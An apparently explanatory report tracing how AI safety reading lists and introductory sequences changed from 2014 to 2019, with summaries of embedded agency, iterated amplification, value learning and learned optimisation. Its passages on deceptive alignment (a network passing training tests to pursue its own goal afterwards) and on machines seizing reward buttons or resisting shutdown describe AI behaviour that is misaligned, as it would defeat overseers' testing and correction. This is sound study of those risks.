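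Leike disagreed with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, about how people could test whether research suited them. Amodei had told Wiblin in an earlier episode that they could take recent papers and see how quickly they could get the methods working. Leike preferred to ask whether someone became obsessed with unsolved puzzles and could explain a new idea clearly. DeepMind employed research engineers who were very good at implementing methods, so its scientists could spend more time on ideas. He said those engineers did not strictly need a doctorate.

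### A guide for engineers

Eight months later, 80,000 Hours published a separate guide for engineers, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). Catherine Olsson wrote it with the charity's staff for people who could already program well enough to pass an interview at Google. She had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience after three years to become a software engineer at OpenAI, and was by then at Google Brain.

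Olsson told them that some jobs required no machine learning. OpenAI's safety team wanted a software engineer to build, among other things, the tools that people use to give feedback to a system in training, and MIRI was hiring software engineers too. For jobs that did require machine learning, applicants should expect to spend at least 200 hours practising how to implement and debug algorithms, but they did not have to do original research, read all the latest papers or "master an extensive reading list".

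Olsson suggested choosing one area that a particular team worked on, such as deep reinforcement learning, defences against altered images, proofs about how a network will behave, or interpretability. The applicant should read a few dozen of its main papers and rebuild a few of the algorithms that the others depended on. This reading list was short compared with Leike's, and nothing on it had to be about safety. Olsson thought beginners would learn more from well-known algorithms. She also advised them to write to the team before they started, so that they didn't spend months on skills the job didn't need.

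The guide accompanied a podcast episode, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), in which Olsson argued that "AI safety" was more than one field. She said that proving theorems about decision theory was completely different work from deep reinforcement learning, and that a newcomer had to decide which kind of work would matter before choosing what to learn. She borrowed the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, in which a community of researchers agrees on the questions, the tools and what counts as progress. Research on altered images had a paradigm in 2018, so a competent engineer could start contributing soon. Other questions did not have one yet, and adding engineers would not help until somebody worked out how to approach them. She said both kinds of work were useful.

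Olsson generally advised people to take the smallest concrete step towards the work and learn from what happened. She credited the idea to "Dive In", a post by Nate Soares, who had written MIRI's much longer course of preparation.

### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

Olsson's main example was Daniel Ziegler, the other guest on the podcast. As an undergraduate at MIT he had helped prove that a file system would never lose its users' data, but he had little experience of machine learning. Stanford still accepted him for a doctorate in the field. He went on leave after two weeks, partly because he had so much to catch up on and partly because he had no research plan of his own that he thought would make a difference.

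In January 2018 he decided to become a research engineer on a safety team and asked Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare. On Amodei's advice, he spent about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning full time with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 of the roughly 50 important papers on a list compiled by Josh Achiam, a researcher on Amodei's team. They spent about an hour and a half reading each paper and half an hour discussing it.

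They then rebuilt a handful of the algorithms from scratch. One was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which trains a neural network to predict how much reward each possible move will bring in the long run. After each move, the program compares its prediction with

reward just received + γ × highest value predicted for the next move,

where γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the network predicted 8 for a move that then earned 1 point and led to a position where it values the best next move at 10. If γ is 0.99, the new estimate is 10.9, so the program adjusts the network to predict a little more than 8 next time.

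Ziegler and his housemate also built some improvements to DQN, which relies on the highest of several uncertain predictions. That prediction is usually too high, and "Double DQN" reduces the error by choosing the next move with one network and valuing it with another. "Prioritized replay" trains the program more often on the past moves that it predicted badly. They also built three policy gradient algorithms, a different type that directly raises the chance of making a move that turned out better than expected.

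They tried each algorithm on an easy task before moving to harder ones, which ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to Atari games such as Breakout. Each algorithm took between two and ten days, though they worked on several at once while experiments ran. When an algorithm half worked, they looked for remaining bugs instead of just adjusting its settings. To help find them, they tracked measurements such as entropy, which shows how random the program's choices are. A program that chooses evenly between two moves has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that makes the same move 99% of the time has about 0.08. If entropy drops sharply early in training, the program has stopped trying alternatives, which may indicate a bug. They kept working on one algorithm until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's own version, and studied OpenAI's code for small details that mattered.

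At two hours a paper, the reading took Ziegler 40 to 60 hours, at most a quarter of the about 240 hours in six ordinary working weeks. The share was probably smaller, since he sometimes programmed for 12 hours a day. He got the job at OpenAI, and afterwards wished he had spent a little more time on the mathematics and basic concepts, the strongest part of Leike's syllabus.

Ziegler and Olsson both thought that other people could do the same. But Ziegler is a single case, and 80,000 Hours chose him because he had succeeded. He was also an unusual beginner, with research experience, a place at Stanford and advice from the person who ran the team he wanted to join. His case does show that OpenAI's safety team would hire an engineer who had begun serious work on machine learning only weeks before.

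MIRI also offered him a job. He had spent the six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview, and he doesn't mention studying decision theory or logic for MIRI's. He turned MIRI down because he thought OpenAI's safety team had the most promising approach. He said that an engineer could join a team that already had a plan, and rely partly on other people's judgement about which research was worth doing. Someone who followed Leike's route would eventually need their own plan.

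### What was on Achiam's list

Achiam's list is now part of OpenAI's free course on deep reinforcement learning, and is longer than the one Ziegler used. The current version, OpenAI's *Key Papers in Deep RL*, has 105 entries, including one from 2019. Six of them come under the heading "Safety":

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with the comment "We need to solve these!"
- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the experiment with the backflipping robot
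- *Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Achiam and colleagues, on learning a task while staying within set limits
- *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, which adds a layer to the system that corrects dangerous actions
- *Trial without Error*, in which a person steps in to prevent disasters during training
- *Leave No Trace*, in which a robot learns to return to its starting position, so that it can avoid doing things it can't undo

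The last four are about safe exploration, which Krakovna had left out of her list as less neglected. Achiam had published research on it, as his biography in *Spinning Up in Deep RL* mentions, so he may have overrepresented it. Another six papers, under a different heading, are about learning from demonstrations or inferring the goals behind them. None of the 105 is about logical uncertainty or decision theory in MIRI's sense.

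One of the six safety papers, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, dates from 2018, so the version of the list that Ziegler read at the start of that year may not have included it. Either way, the list he used to prepare for a job in AI safety was almost entirely about how to make reinforcement learning work.

### What 80,000 Hours recommends now

80,000 Hours later added notices to both guides. In February 2022 it told engineers that safety teams seemed to need them even more than in 2018, and that they could start with less knowledge of AI safety than Olsson's guide implied. In April 2024 it warned that the field had moved on since Leike wrote his syllabus, and recommended newer courses. In June 2025 it published its own list of 67 resources, *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* The version online in July 2026 consists largely of courses, project ideas, fellowships and advice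 from researchers, and has no entry for decision theory or MIRI. In its main guide to the career, 80,000 Hours still lists MIRI among the organisations that do theoretical work, but warns that theory offers fewer jobs. It also continues to distinguish Leike's route from Olsson's, saying that most people who lead research have a doctorate, while engineers can often do without one.

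## What did the Alignment Forum's first sequences teach?

In 2018, much of the debate about how to make AI safe took place in blog posts scattered over several websites. The AI Alignment Forum tried to bring it together. Its team arranged for researchers to write or assemble three introductory series of posts, which the site calls sequences, and published about one instalment a day from the launch on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Oliver Habryka (2018) hoped the sequences would become a major part of how new people got involved in the research.

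### From MIRI's forum to a shared one

MIRI had opened the site's predecessor, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, to the public on 18 March 2015. At least four of the eight articles MIRI listed in *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) were about decision theory. Patrick LaVictoire (2015) explained in *Welcome new contributors* that many early users had come from a closed email group on decision theory. General advances in machine learning were off-topic unless someone applied them directly to MIRI's problems.

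When the new site's founders announced its beta in July 2018, they described agent foundations as one paradigm and said researchers in other paradigms needed to communicate with those working in it. They started with 50 to 100 members from MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI, FHI and their collaborators. Only members could post, but the software copied everything to LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and members could promote a good comment to the forum. A newcomer could get noticed that way, although the founders expected to admit new members rarely.

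The founders also surveyed the people they had invited to the beta, and 34 replied. Respondents rated how often they would want to see various kinds of post if the forum had one new post a day, where 4 meant once every week or two and 5 meant a third of all posts. New theory of the kind MIRI or CHAI produced averaged 4.4, and new machine learning work of the kind OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams produced averaged 4.2. The gap would have disappeared if about seven people had each rated theory one step lower. The theory category also combined MIRI's work on logic with CHAI's work on robots that learn what people want, so the 4.4 doesn't measure interest in agent foundations alone.

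Clearer explanations of old ideas averaged only 3.7. The sequences were mostly that, and the members presumably did not need them.

### Emmy and the two banknotes

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) came first, both as hand-drawn pictures and as plain text. MIRI later told newcomers to start with it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant turned it into a paper in early 2019 and substantially revised every version in August 2020.

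The revised paper (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) has two main characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold an exact model of it, and she is made of the same parts as the world around her, so she can alter herself or break.

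Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, describes Alexei well. It represents each possible world as a program and, like Solomonoff's predictor, gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI, so it can't treat itself as part of any world it considers. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood Alexei, and split the task into four subproblems.

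| Subproblem | What Emmy has to do | Areas from Soares's guide that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Choose, when her choice is just another fact about the world | Decision theory |
| Embedded world-models | Model a world bigger than herself | Realistic world-models; logical uncertainty |
| Robust delegation | Pass her goals on to a smarter successor | Vingean reflection; value learning; corrigibility |
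| Subsystem alignment | Keep her own parts from working against her | None |

All six of Soares's areas fit in the first three rows, and only the fourth row would have been new to someone who had finished his guide. Demski and Garrabrant called the series largely a refactoring of the 2014 agenda.

*Embedded Agency* began its discussion of decision theory with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about money. It looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is bigger than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it would get $10 by taking the other note.

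Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose someone could prove P. The agent would eventually find the proof and take the 5.
2. It would then get 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half would count as true as well, because its "if" part is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, and can prove that sentence.
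4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
5. The agent therefore proves P and takes the 5.

The same theorem guarantees cooperation between two players who search for proofs about each other. Here it gives the agent a bad reason to avoid the better note. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent never takes the 10 and so never makes P false.

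Readers objected in the comments under *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the instalment that introduced the problem. One pointed out that people take the $10 without difficulty. Demski replied that someone who knows they will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about what taking the $5 would imply, for instance that they must be blind. These ideas are harmless because the person takes the $10 anyway. The formal agent goes wrong because its absurd idea is about taking the $10.

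A commenter called Gurkenglas suggested that the agent should always keep a tiny chance, ε, of taking the other note. If it has proved P and mostly takes the 5, it expects to get 5 × (1 − ε), or 5 − 5ε, but will actually get 5 × (1 − ε) + 10ε, or 5 + 5ε. P would then be false, and the circular argument would fail. Garrabrant answered by adding a twin with the same code and a rule that both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that the two will match, which makes taking the 10 better. It can also prove, by the argument above, that its twin takes the 5, which makes taking the 10 worth nothing. Garrabrant assumed that an agent with two contradictory answers would default to the 5. The twin would then do the same, so the original problem would return.

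Demski and Garrabrant had another reason to doubt fixes that make an agent occasionally try each option. A security guard whose employer can read the guard's code might go unpunished for stealing once at random, because the employer could neither predict the theft nor see it as part of the guard's character. But the employer would never hire a guard who had learned from this that stealing pays and made a habit of it.

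A card game shows what updateless decision theory adds. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability *p* that it is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws Low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 each time she draws one, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless agent keeps the card hidden even after seeing that it is Low, because that is the policy it would have chosen beforehand. But to choose a policy beforehand, an agent has to foresee every situation it might meet, and Emmy's mind is too small to do that.

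That leads to the second subproblem. A standard Bayesian reasoner treats its hypotheses like a panel of experts and shifts its trust towards those who predict well. If it starts with a trust of 1/1,000 in one expert, its predictions will never be more than log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, worse in total than that expert's. (It loses one bit each time it gives a 50% chance to something the expert rightly called certain.) This guarantee helps less when every expert is wrong. If a coin is fair and the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, the reasoner's confidence swings between them forever. Researchers were still working on such problems in 2025, when *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proved that some of the failures people had attributed to AIXI do occur in one of its variants.

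In discussing robust delegation, Demski and Garrabrant described a machine whose makers press a reward button whenever they like what it does. A clever machine will try to seize the button. Replacing the button with a box that works out what people would want doesn't help if the machine's goal is to get high scores from the box, because it will then tamper with the box. But if the machine uses the box as it is now to score its plans, a plan to tamper with the box will get a low score. Even then, if the box measures how satisfied people are, the machine might give them a drug that makes them want nothing but the drug.

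Soares and Fallenstein had presented these topics in 2014 as useful to understand for making AI safe. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the series' conclusion, presented them as an intellectual puzzle. The writer worried that people would build powerful systems while confused about what an agent is. The writer was not imagining that future machines would be written in formal logic, or that a particular machine would fail because it was bad at "if" questions. This worry is more plausible than a prediction that real machines will pass up $10 notes, but it is also harder to test, and a student deciding how to spend five years might reasonably have wanted more support for it.

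Rohin Shah, a CHAI researcher who edited the third sequence, gave an outsider's reaction in *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018), warning that he was rambling about topics he had not thought much about. He thought a machine might get by in practice by learning what causes what, without a perfect theory of choice. He was more worried that every hypothesis the machine considers could be wrong, since this already causes very bad results in machine learning and he knew of no fix.

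### Iterated Amplification

In the 2017 backflip experiment, people could teach a robot because they could see which of two clips was better. But a person may be unable to do or judge some tasks, and OpenAI gave the example of designing a complicated transit system. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, had a plan for training machines on such tasks, which he set out in *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a sequence with a preface and 22 posts. Some of the posts were already familiar, including *Approval-Directed Agents*, which had received CHAI's top rating in 2016.

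The plan works in rounds:

1. Researchers train a model to answer simple questions as a particular person would.
2. That person takes on a harder question with the help of several copies of the model. She breaks it into parts, gives each copy a part, and combines their answers. This is the amplification.
3. The researchers train a new model to produce the same final answers directly, without the team. This step is called distillation.
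4. She tackles still harder questions with copies of the new model, and so on.

If she splits each question into ten, then after five rounds the model is imitating a tree of work with up to 100,000 questions at the bottom, though she has never dealt with more than ten at once. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post in the sequence, compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and training then teaches the network to suggest the improved moves directly.

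In his preface to the Iterated Amplification sequence, Christiano set out what the plan depends on. He hoped that a team of well-intentioned agents could be smarter than any of its members and still be well-intentioned, and that an overseer smarter than the agent in training could safely judge its work. He also hoped that training would need so little feedback that a slow, expensive overseer would do. If all this is true, the process can start with a well-intentioned person, and the best team so far can always train a slightly smarter successor, as in a mathematical induction.

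An induction fails if any step fails. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving the machine's good intentions, the chance that they would survive 50 rounds would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that a round could go wrong if the person at the top used her great computing power for a brute-force search, which could turn up a plan that looks good but isn't. Christiano had asked for objections himself. One obstacle he mentioned in *Prize for probable problems* was that some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and yet impossible to break up safely.

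The sequence includes one paper with experiments, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. They tested the scheme on simple algorithmic problems, with a program standing in for the person. In one problem, each number in a set leads to another, and the model has to work out where a number leads after many jumps. The question "where do 64 jumps from here lead?" splits into "where do 32 jumps lead?" and "where do 32 more lead from there?" The models learned such tasks without seeing the right answers to the hard questions. But these problems split neatly into smaller ones, and nobody knew whether the problem of designing a transit system would too.

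A reader who had found the sequence through the forum's advice for beginners later asked whether anyone was still pursuing the idea. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train very capable systems, but that he now saw limits to it, because the tree of questions seemed able to grow only as far as the models' abilities allowed. He had moved on to a related method. A more basic weakness of the sequence as an introduction was its difficulty. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Nguyen found that it could be "quite difficult to understand" and that no other account was both easy and complete.

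### Value Learning

Shah wrote some of the third sequence and collected the rest from other people. It began with *ambitious* value learning, where a machine observes human behaviour and works out a complete statement of what people want, which it can then safely maximise. Shah assumed the machine had unlimited data and computing power, to see whether this is possible even in principle.

Christiano contributed a post on why that would not be enough. Suppose the machine knew exactly what a person would do in every situation. If it assumed she always acts perfectly, it would conclude that she wants everything she does, mistakes included, and could never do better than copy her. To improve on her, it would have to know which of her actions are mistakes.

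Stuart Armstrong showed in another post that her behaviour can't settle this. He described a person by a planner *p*, which turns values *R* into behaviour *p*(*R*). The machine sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of planner and values fit it. Take someone who always chooses tea:

| Her planner | Her values | What a machine would do with those values |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what she values most | Likes tea | Make tea |
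| Picks what she values least | Hates tea | Get rid of the tea |
| Picks tea whatever she values | Cares about nothing | Anything at all |

More observations don't help, because all three rows predict the same choices. Preferring the simplest explanation barely helps either, because the second row is just the first with two minus signs added and takes hardly any longer to describe. People rule out the second row because they already have assumptions about each other, and someone would have to give the machine those assumptions.

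In *narrow* value learning, a system learns what people want in a particular task and doesn't generalise to unfamiliar circumstances. A travel assistant has to learn that its user hates early flights, but not her views on the future of civilisation. The backflip experiment was an example, as is much of the work that uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Shah was interested in people's ability to keep correcting such a system while they use it, which means its first guess at their wishes doesn't have to be right.

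### Must an intelligent machine have goals?

Between his posts on the two kinds of value learning, Shah questioned an assumption behind the ambitious kind, that an advanced AI will be maximising something. People often defended this assumption with coherence theorems. Suppose a traveller prefers the beach to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the beach, and will pay $1 for each switch to a place she likes better. A travel agent can charge her $3 for three switches that bring her back to where she started, and then do it again. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules, one of which forbids such circles, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. It seemed to follow that a very intelligent machine, which wouldn't let itself be exploited, would pursue a goal, and so would gather resources and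 resist being switched off.

In December 2018, Shah replied that the theorem doesn't imply this, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For any machine, define a function over complete histories of the world:

U(history) = 1 if the machine's every action in it is one it would in fact take, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function rewards twitching. It satisfies the theorem, but nobody would say that it is pursuing a goal or worry about it taking over the world. The travel agent can exploit the traveller only because we assumed that she cares about money and destinations. The theorem doesn't determine what a machine will care about, so predicting that it will have dangerous goals requires another premise.

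Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, accepted Shah's mathematics but thought he had refuted something Eliezer Yudkowsky had not meant to claim. She argued that the twitching robot's utility function is just its whole program written out again. In her view, that isn't true of a machine that does well at a simple goal in many different environments, which is the kind people want to build.

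Katja Grace, who had run MIRI's *Superintelligence* reading group, argued in 2021 that coherence still pushes machines towards having goals. In her view, most systems start out with some confused preferences about the world. If they, or the people who improve them, keep removing the contradictions that leave them worse off, they will move towards consistent goals about the world, not towards the twitching robot's. This seems right for systems that already have such preferences, but it doesn't show that all useful systems start with them.

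Others thought Shah had conceded too much. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that a machine can avoid exploitation without maximising anything. A student may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, and still be unable to if the medical salary rises by $100. She breaks the theorem's rules, since she can't compare every pair of options. But she can't be drained of money if she refuses any option that is worse than one she has already turned down.

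Shah wrote in a later post that people might well build machines with goals because they would be efficient and useful. In that case, the danger depends partly on what developers choose to build, and researchers could work on offering them an alternative. For a newcomer who had learned the subject from *Superintelligence*, this was probably the most surprising idea in the three sequences.

### Why these three?

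The forum's team chose one sequence from MIRI, one from OpenAI and one from CHAI. The old forum had been almost entirely about MIRI's research problems, which now made up a third of the introductory reading on the new one. DeepMind's safety team, one of the largest, had no sequence.

All three sequences are mainly about concepts. Christiano's plan and Shah's puzzles concern machine learning, but someone could have read every instalment without writing any code. Olsson's guide for engineers, published the same month, recommended almost the opposite way to start. The team may still have valued experiments. Researchers could publish experimental results at a conference, but they had few other places to publish a half-finished argument about what a utility function is. The team also needed authors with a lot of material ready, and Christiano and MIRI's researchers had been writing posts for years.

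Readers seem to have liked MIRI's *Embedded Agency* best. Its full text has 209 points in the archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, compared with 48 for Shah's post on the future of ambitious value learning and 44 for Christiano's preface. The comparison favours *Embedded Agency*, because the other two scores are for single instalments rather than a complete work, and because LessWrong's readers had been discussing decision theory for a decade.

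### Optimisers inside trained networks

The next influential sequence was *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant, published as a paper and a series of posts in June 2019. It examined how the fourth of Emmy's problems, trouble from her own parts, might arise in a neural network.

Training is a search in which an algorithm adjusts a network's settings until the network scores well on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues called this algorithm the *base optimiser*. If the task is hard enough, the best network it finds may also work by searching, in this case through plans for one that meets an objective of its own. They called such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "within". The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for having surviving descendants.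 But people want food, friendship and sex, and they invented contraception to avoid having children.

This splits what designers had seen as one problem into two. *Outer alignment* means choosing a base objective that matches what people want. *Inner alignment* means getting a network whose own objective matches the base objective. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for a clean floor, but the network learns the objective of collecting dirt. In training, collecting dirt cleans the floor. In a house with pot plants, the robot may vacuum soil out of the pots, which collects dirt faster but doesn't clean the floor.

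Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about what they called *deceptive alignment*. If a network cares about what happens after training, understands that training will change it if it scores badly, and expects training to end, it has a reason to behave perfectly until then and pursue its own objective afterwards. Tests during training would not reveal this, because the network would deliberately pass them.

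In their 2020 revision, Demski and Garrabrant added an argument about how hard it is to trust a system through testing alone. Their example is a program that should only ever print 1, where printing a 0 would be a catastrophe. Nobody can read its code, so people can only watch its output. To be certain that a program of length *L* is safe, they would have to watch for longer than any program of that length can print 1s before its first 0. As *L* increases, that time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Mathematicians have found some values of a closely related quantity, the longest that a simple kind of computer can run before stopping. It is 107 steps for a computer with four internal states and 47,176,870 for one with five. Real networks may be far from this worst case, but the argument explains why Demski and Garrabrant wanted people to understand what is inside a system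 as well as test it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* is hard to classify as either theory or machine learning. It has no experiments and almost no mathematics, and one of its authors had just written MIRI's introduction to embedded agency. Yet it is about what ordinary training might produce, and an experimenter could look for its examples in real networks. MIRI's own series later adopted its term for these inner searchers. The first version of *Embedded Agency* called them "optimization daemons", but Demski and Garrabrant changed this to "mesa-optimizers" to match, according to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*. In June 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's *The Library* still listed *Risks from Learned Optimization* alongside the three original sequences.

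## By how much did the balance shift between 2014 and 2019?

By the end of 2018, a newcomer could choose between MIRI's guide, which was mostly about ideal reasoning, and several lists that were mostly about other topics. The entry counts below give a rough measure of the difference. The compilers published no such totals, so these counts were made for this report, and someone else sorting the same entries would get slightly different numbers.

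### Sorting the entries

Each entry belongs to one of five classes:

- *Agent foundations*: decision theory, logical uncertainty, embedded agency, and how a machine could trust its own reasoning or a successor's.
- *Reward learning and oversight*: how a machine gets its goals from people, and whether people can check, correct or stop it.
- *Robustness and interpretability*: how trained systems behave in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and what goes on inside them.
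- *General prerequisites*: textbooks and courses that would be equally useful to someone in another field.
- *Motivation and strategy*: why the problem matters, along with overviews that cover several kinds of research at once.

The theory share of a list is then

agent foundations ÷ (agent foundations + reward learning and oversight + robustness and interpretability).

The formula leaves out the last two classes because a statistics textbook or a copy of *Superintelligence* could lead to any kind of research.

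Entries normally keep the category that the list's compiler gave them. Corrigibility is an exception. MIRI treated it as part of agent foundations, but it is about whether people can correct a machine, so here it counts as oversight on every list.

Soares numbered the readings he most wanted people to work through and mentioned others in passing. The version of his guide with notes up to June 2022 has 31 numbered readings: 4 on realistic world-models, 10 on decision theory, 5 on logical uncertainty, 4 on Vingean reflection, 4 on corrigibility and 4 on value learning. The first four topics are agent foundations, so theory makes up 23 of the 31 readings, or 74%. MIRI has only lightly updated the guide since 2015, so a reader that year would have found roughly the same list.

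CHAI's bibliography is much longer. The archived copy has 210 entries, 115 of them in the seven technical categories. A second count of the four largest categories gave the same totals.

| CHAI category | Class | All entries | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 1 | From 2014 or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational work | Agent foundations | 20 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Corrigibility | Reward learning and oversight | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
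| Interactive AI | Reward learning and oversight | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Preference inference | Reward learning and oversight | 17 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Reward engineering | Reward learning and oversight | 15 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Robustness | Robustness and interpretability | 24 | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| Transparency | Robustness and interpretability | 28 | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| Total | | 115 | 53 | 11 | 46 |

The theory share is 20 ÷ 115, or 17%. Three entries appear to be repeats, including one for a second version of *Logical Induction*. Without them, the share is 19 ÷ 112, which is still 17%.

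### The five lists compared

| List and version | Agent foundations | Reward learning and oversight | Robustness and interpretability | Prerequisites | Motivation and strategy | Theory share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's guide, readings mostly from 2015 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 74% |
| Leike's syllabus, August 2016 with later notes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 4 | None |
| CHAI's bibliography, about December 2016 | 20 | 43 | 52 | 56 | 39 | 17% |
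| Krakovna's list, 2017 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 6% |
| Alignment Forum's first sequences, late 2018 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

(Soares's prerequisites are subjects, such as topology, because he usually recommended one book for each. CHAI's cognitive science readings count as prerequisites, and its readings on moral theory as strategy.)

A theory share can't be calculated for Leike's syllabus. All 19 of his textbooks are prerequisites and the only research he listed was the four agendas, so the share would be zero divided by zero. His syllabus therefore isn't evidence that he opposed theory.

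Krakovna's own blog had a version of the list dated 19 October 2017, according to the Krakovna entry in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography.

The Forum's figure means little by itself, because a share of three sequences can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Counting instalments instead of sequences would lower it. *Embedded Agency* has 6 instalments (an introduction, one on each of its four subproblems, and a conclusion), and *Iterated Amplification* has 23, including its preface. Theory therefore makes up 6 of the 29 instalments in those two sequences, or 21%, and less once *Value Learning* is included.

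CHAI's list includes 20 works of agent foundations, nearly as many as Soares's 23. Its percentage is much lower because it also includes 95 other technical works. A student could still have learned MIRI's subject from CHAI's list, though probably not from Krakovna's, which has one paper on it.

The theory had also changed. Only about ten of Soares's 31 readings seem to reappear in CHAI's bibliography. (The archived copy has lost some titles, so a few matches are based on authors and dates.) The bibliography includes three of his ten readings on decision theory but none of his five on logical uncertainty, presumably because *Logical Induction* had superseded the latter.

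### Moving the doubtful entries

Some entries could reasonably be classified in more than one way. An example is Peter de Blanc's paper on what happens to a machine's goals when its picture of the world changes. Soares listed it under realistic world-models, while CHAI apparently listed it under moral theory.

Suppose first that theory gets every doubtful entry. All of Soares's readings then count, since MIRI considered corrigibility and value learning part of its agenda, and his share rises to 100%. On CHAI's list, 15 entries move:

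- the six on corrigibility, and a second listing of one of them under robustness
- five on how idealised agents might tamper with their rewards or with the process that sets their goals
- Daniel Dewey's paper on learning what to value
- Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers
- MIRI's machine learning agenda

CHAI's share becomes 35 ÷ 115, or 30%. By the same rule, eight of Krakovna's entries move (four on interruptibility, three on reward tampering and one on low-impact AI), which raises the share from 1 ÷ 18 to 9 ÷ 18, or 50%. The Forum's share would be 67% if *Value Learning* counted as theory. There is a case for counting it that way, because much of it concerns an imaginary machine with unlimited data.

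Now suppose we don't count the doubtful entries as theory. De Blanc's paper is partly about goals, and moving it out of theory lowers Soares's share to 22 ÷ 31, or 71%. CHAI's foundational work includes a book, a paper and a thesis on ideal reinforcement learners that stand outside their environments. If we count these as prerequisites instead, CHAI's share is 17 ÷ 112, or 15%. Krakovna's and the Forum's shares don't change.

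| List | Lowest share | Main count | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's guide | 71% | 74% | 100% |
| CHAI's bibliography | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Krakovna's list | 6% | 6% | 50% |
| Alignment Forum's sequences | 33% | 33% | 67% |

Even Soares's lowest figure is above everyone else's highest, so the gap between MIRI and the others doesn't depend on how we sort the doubtful entries, though the order of the other three does. Krakovna's range is wide because many papers on the list use theory to study oversight.

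The strategy share of Krakovna's list also depends on how research agendas are classified. She lists them under technical overviews, which count as strategy here, while CHAI put each agenda in a technical category. If we classify the three main agendas on her list as CHAI did, the share is 2 ÷ 21, or 10%.

The gap widens slightly if we count only CHAI's most recommended works. Of its 11 top-rated technical works, one (9%) is on agent foundations. Among works rated 1 or 2, the share is 9 of 53 (17%), the same as for the whole list, so the compilers didn't consistently give theory low ratings. Soares didn't rate works, but he listed one paper first in each of his six areas, and four of those six papers (67%) are on agent foundations.

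### MIRI changed little, and others began to publish

The average list could have moved away from theory in two ways. MIRI could have changed its recommendations, or other organisations could have begun publishing lists with less theory.

MIRI changed its prerequisites more than its research topics. Soares added statistics, machine learning and AI to the basics but kept the same six research areas, four of which were in agent foundations.

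The exception is the September 2016 note about the machine learning agenda. If that agenda's eight problems count as part of the guide, agent foundations fell from 4 of 6 topics (67%) to 4 of 14 (29%). But *Embedded Agency*, which MIRI recommended as the starting point from March 2019, is entirely about agent foundations. If MIRI's advice moved towards machine learning in 2016, it had moved back by 2019.

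The other lists account for nearly all of the fall. In 2015 Soares's guide was the only one of the five, so the average theory share was 74%. Averaging the four lists that have a share by the end of 2018 gives

(74 + 17 + 6 + 33) ÷ 4 = 33%, to the nearest whole number,

even though Soares's share is the same in both years. Pooling the entries on the three long lists gives 44 ÷ 164, or 27%. The average newcomer's reading may have changed by more or less than this, depending on how many people used each list.

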